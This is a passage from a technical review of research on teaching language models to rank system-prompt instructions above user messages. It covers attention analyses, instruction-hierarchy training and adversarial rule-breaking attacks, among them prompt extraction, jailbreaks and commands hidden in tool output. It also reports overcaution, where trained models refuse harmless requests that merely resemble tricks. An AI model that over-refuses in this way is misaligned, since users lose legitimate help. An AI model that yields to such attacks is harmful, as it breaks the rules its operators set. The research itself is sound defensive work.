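Chen and colleagues describe the shift as systematic and statistically significant. They add that attention weights don't strictly prove a cause, but they present the shift as the mechanism behind HIPO's success. Half a percentage point is a small change to support that claim. Attention steering could produce the same rise by multiplying the system tokens' weights by 1.035, a far smaller factor than steering experiments have used. In the five-token example, that factor would raise the system share from 0.50 to 0.51, far short of the 0.6 at which that head starts to favor English. Split-softmax, which raises the share directly, hardly changed compliance on the same test pairs.

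The average change can be small even if a few heads change a lot. If one head in a hundred moved half of its attention to the system prompt and the others stayed the same, the average would rise by half a percentage point. Editing the right heads can change a model's choice, so a shift concentrated in a few heads might matter a great deal. The analysis doesn't break the change down by head.

The choice of heads adds another difficulty. Heads that reach far back will give much of their attention to the system prompt in any model, because it comes first. They are also the heads most likely to attend to an attention sink. Nearly two thirds of the attention went to the farthest fifth of the prompt, which is consistent with a sink. The original model also gave the system prompt about eight times as much attention as the user's message, yet it complied poorly. Unless one excludes the sink, the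 attention in these heads contradicts the premise on which Shi and colleagues built FocalLoRA, that models attend too much to the user.

The analysis includes the first token. Suppose that token held 60 of the 82 points before training. If it still held 60 afterward, the rest of the system prompt went from 22.2 to 22.7 points. If the first token gained that half point instead, the instructions gained nothing, and if it gained more, they lost attention even though the total rose. The appendix contains no check for this, such as repeating the measurement without the first few tokens.

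The data also don't link the shift to obedience. Chen and colleagues report no attention figures for the models that went through supervised training, DPO or training for compliance alone, and none for the other four models under HIPO. Figures for the compliance-only version of Qwen3-1.7B would be especially useful, because it obeyed more than the HIPO version. If its system share hadn't risen, the shift could hardly explain obedience. The model trained only to satisfy users would also be a good control. Its compliance fell to 0.49, so a similar rise in its system share would suggest that the shift is a side effect of reinforcement learning in general.

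The 200 prompts also include the pairs without a conflict. Separate figures for the conflicting half, or for the prompts where the model obeyed only after HIPO, would show whether attention shifted on the prompts where behavior changed.

Finally, the last token of the prompt is only one position. Attention there matters for the first word of the reply, but a rule such as "end with a question" has to take effect much later. Training could leave attention to the system prompt unchanged at the start of the reply and increase it later on.

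### Measuring attention throughout training

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) used a design that avoids several of these problems. The study fine-tuned seven models on records of agents carrying out tasks, for 800 updates with eight examples per update. For every environment, it fed the model the same 500 prompts and responses at each stage of training. It measured the average attention that a response token gave to each token of the task description. Because the text stayed the same, differences in reply length or wording could not affect the result.

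Attention to the task description fell during training, even though every example included the full description. According to the study, the recent steps of a task are often enough to predict the next one, so training strengthens attention to them and weakens attention to the stated goal. This follows from the rule that a token's attention score rises only if the token helps more than the head's current average. A task description isn't necessarily a system prompt, but it plays a similar role, and the result shows that fine-tuning on successful behavior can reduce attention to the instructions behind it.

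Rewards for following instructions may have the opposite effect. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes HiR, a reinforcement learning method that reuses failed attempts as successes. After training, Llama 3.2 3B attended more to the words that stated a requirement and less to irrelevant words. The increase was larger than with a more conventional form of reinforcement learning. This change is more specific than a higher system share, because it separates the words of a rule from the text around them. However, the requirements didn't compete with instructions of a different rank, so the model didn't need to learn which source should take priority.

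### Teaching the hierarchy by example

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples, without attention losses or architectural changes. When instructions agreed, OpenAI split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed them at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. When instructions conflicted, OpenAI trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

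Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests. These results measured only behavior, so they don't show whether attention shifted. A model that answers as if it hadn't seen an instruction might attend to it less, or might attend to it closely enough to recognize that it should ignore it.

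IH-Challenge, OpenAI's 2026 training set, trains models with rewards instead of fixed answers. Each task has a high-ranking rule that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. During training, another language model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break the rule, then tests and revises it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Guo and colleagues found that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When 127 people tried to make the models break the rules and could refine their attacks, they succeeded on 36% of tasks against the original model and 12% against the trained one.

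The rewards could also have taught the model the shortcut of refusing anything that looks like a trick. To prevent this, the training set includes harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these examples, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77% to 61%. Even with them, the trained model scored a little lower than the original on a measure of user preference, 0.40 compared with 0.46. Guo and colleagues didn't examine attention.

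Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about the conflict before answering. Their training set, VerIH, has 7,192 prompts with requirements that a program can check. In half of them, a language model rewrote the user's message to contradict the system prompt. For example, the system prompt asks for at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for no special formatting. These are the scores on conflicts in the IHEval benchmark:

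| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and a hint | After training on VerIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18% | 32% | 34% | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 35% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29% | 41% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43% | 71% | 91% | 93% |

The hint is a short text in the system prompt that tells the model to think about how the two messages relate and to put the system prompt first. Training added 17 to 23 points to what the hint achieved for the smaller models, but less than 2 for the largest and newest model. That model could already apply the hierarchy and mostly needed a reminder. The content of the reward mattered too, since training Qwen3-8B with random rewards brought no gain on IHEval.

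Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues report changes in behavior, but their method could increase obedience without increasing direct attention to the system prompt. If the model writes in its reasoning that the system prompt requires highlighting in the answer, the rule also appears right before the answer, and later tokens can pick it up there. Measuring the system prompt's share of attention during the answer would miss this relay. That share might even fall, because the reasoning adds tokens that compete with the system prompt for attention.

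In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (October 2026) separate attention from obedience still more sharply, with a training set built from 99 simple text operations, such as reversing a text or deleting its vowels. They put one operation in the system prompt and another in the user's message, and each asks the model to process the message that contains the other. If the system prompt says to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt, the correct reply is the user's sentence, unchanged, between tags.

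Programs computed the right and wrong reply for each pair, which gave 9,544 examples for DPO. Every pair also appears with the two operations swapped, so a preference for one operation over another doesn't help the model. The model could still learn to apply whatever comes first to whatever comes second, because the system prompt always precedes the user's message.

The researchers also tested other kinds of conflict, such as users who contradict a formatting rule and commands hidden in tool output. They divided each model's score under conflict by its score without one. After training, this ratio rose by 34 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19 points for Gemma 4 12B, while average performance on tasks without a conflict changed by less than 2 points. Part of what the models learned may have been how to carry out text operations more accurately. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B gave 7,511 replies that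 matched neither operation's result, and in 81% of these it had chosen the right operation but carried it out incorrectly.

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues did not measure attention, but in their task, disobedient replies should have a higher system share than obedient ones. To obey the system prompt, the model has to reproduce or transform the user's message piece by piece, so many heads should attend to the user's words throughout the reply. A model that disobeys has to work through the system prompt in the same way.
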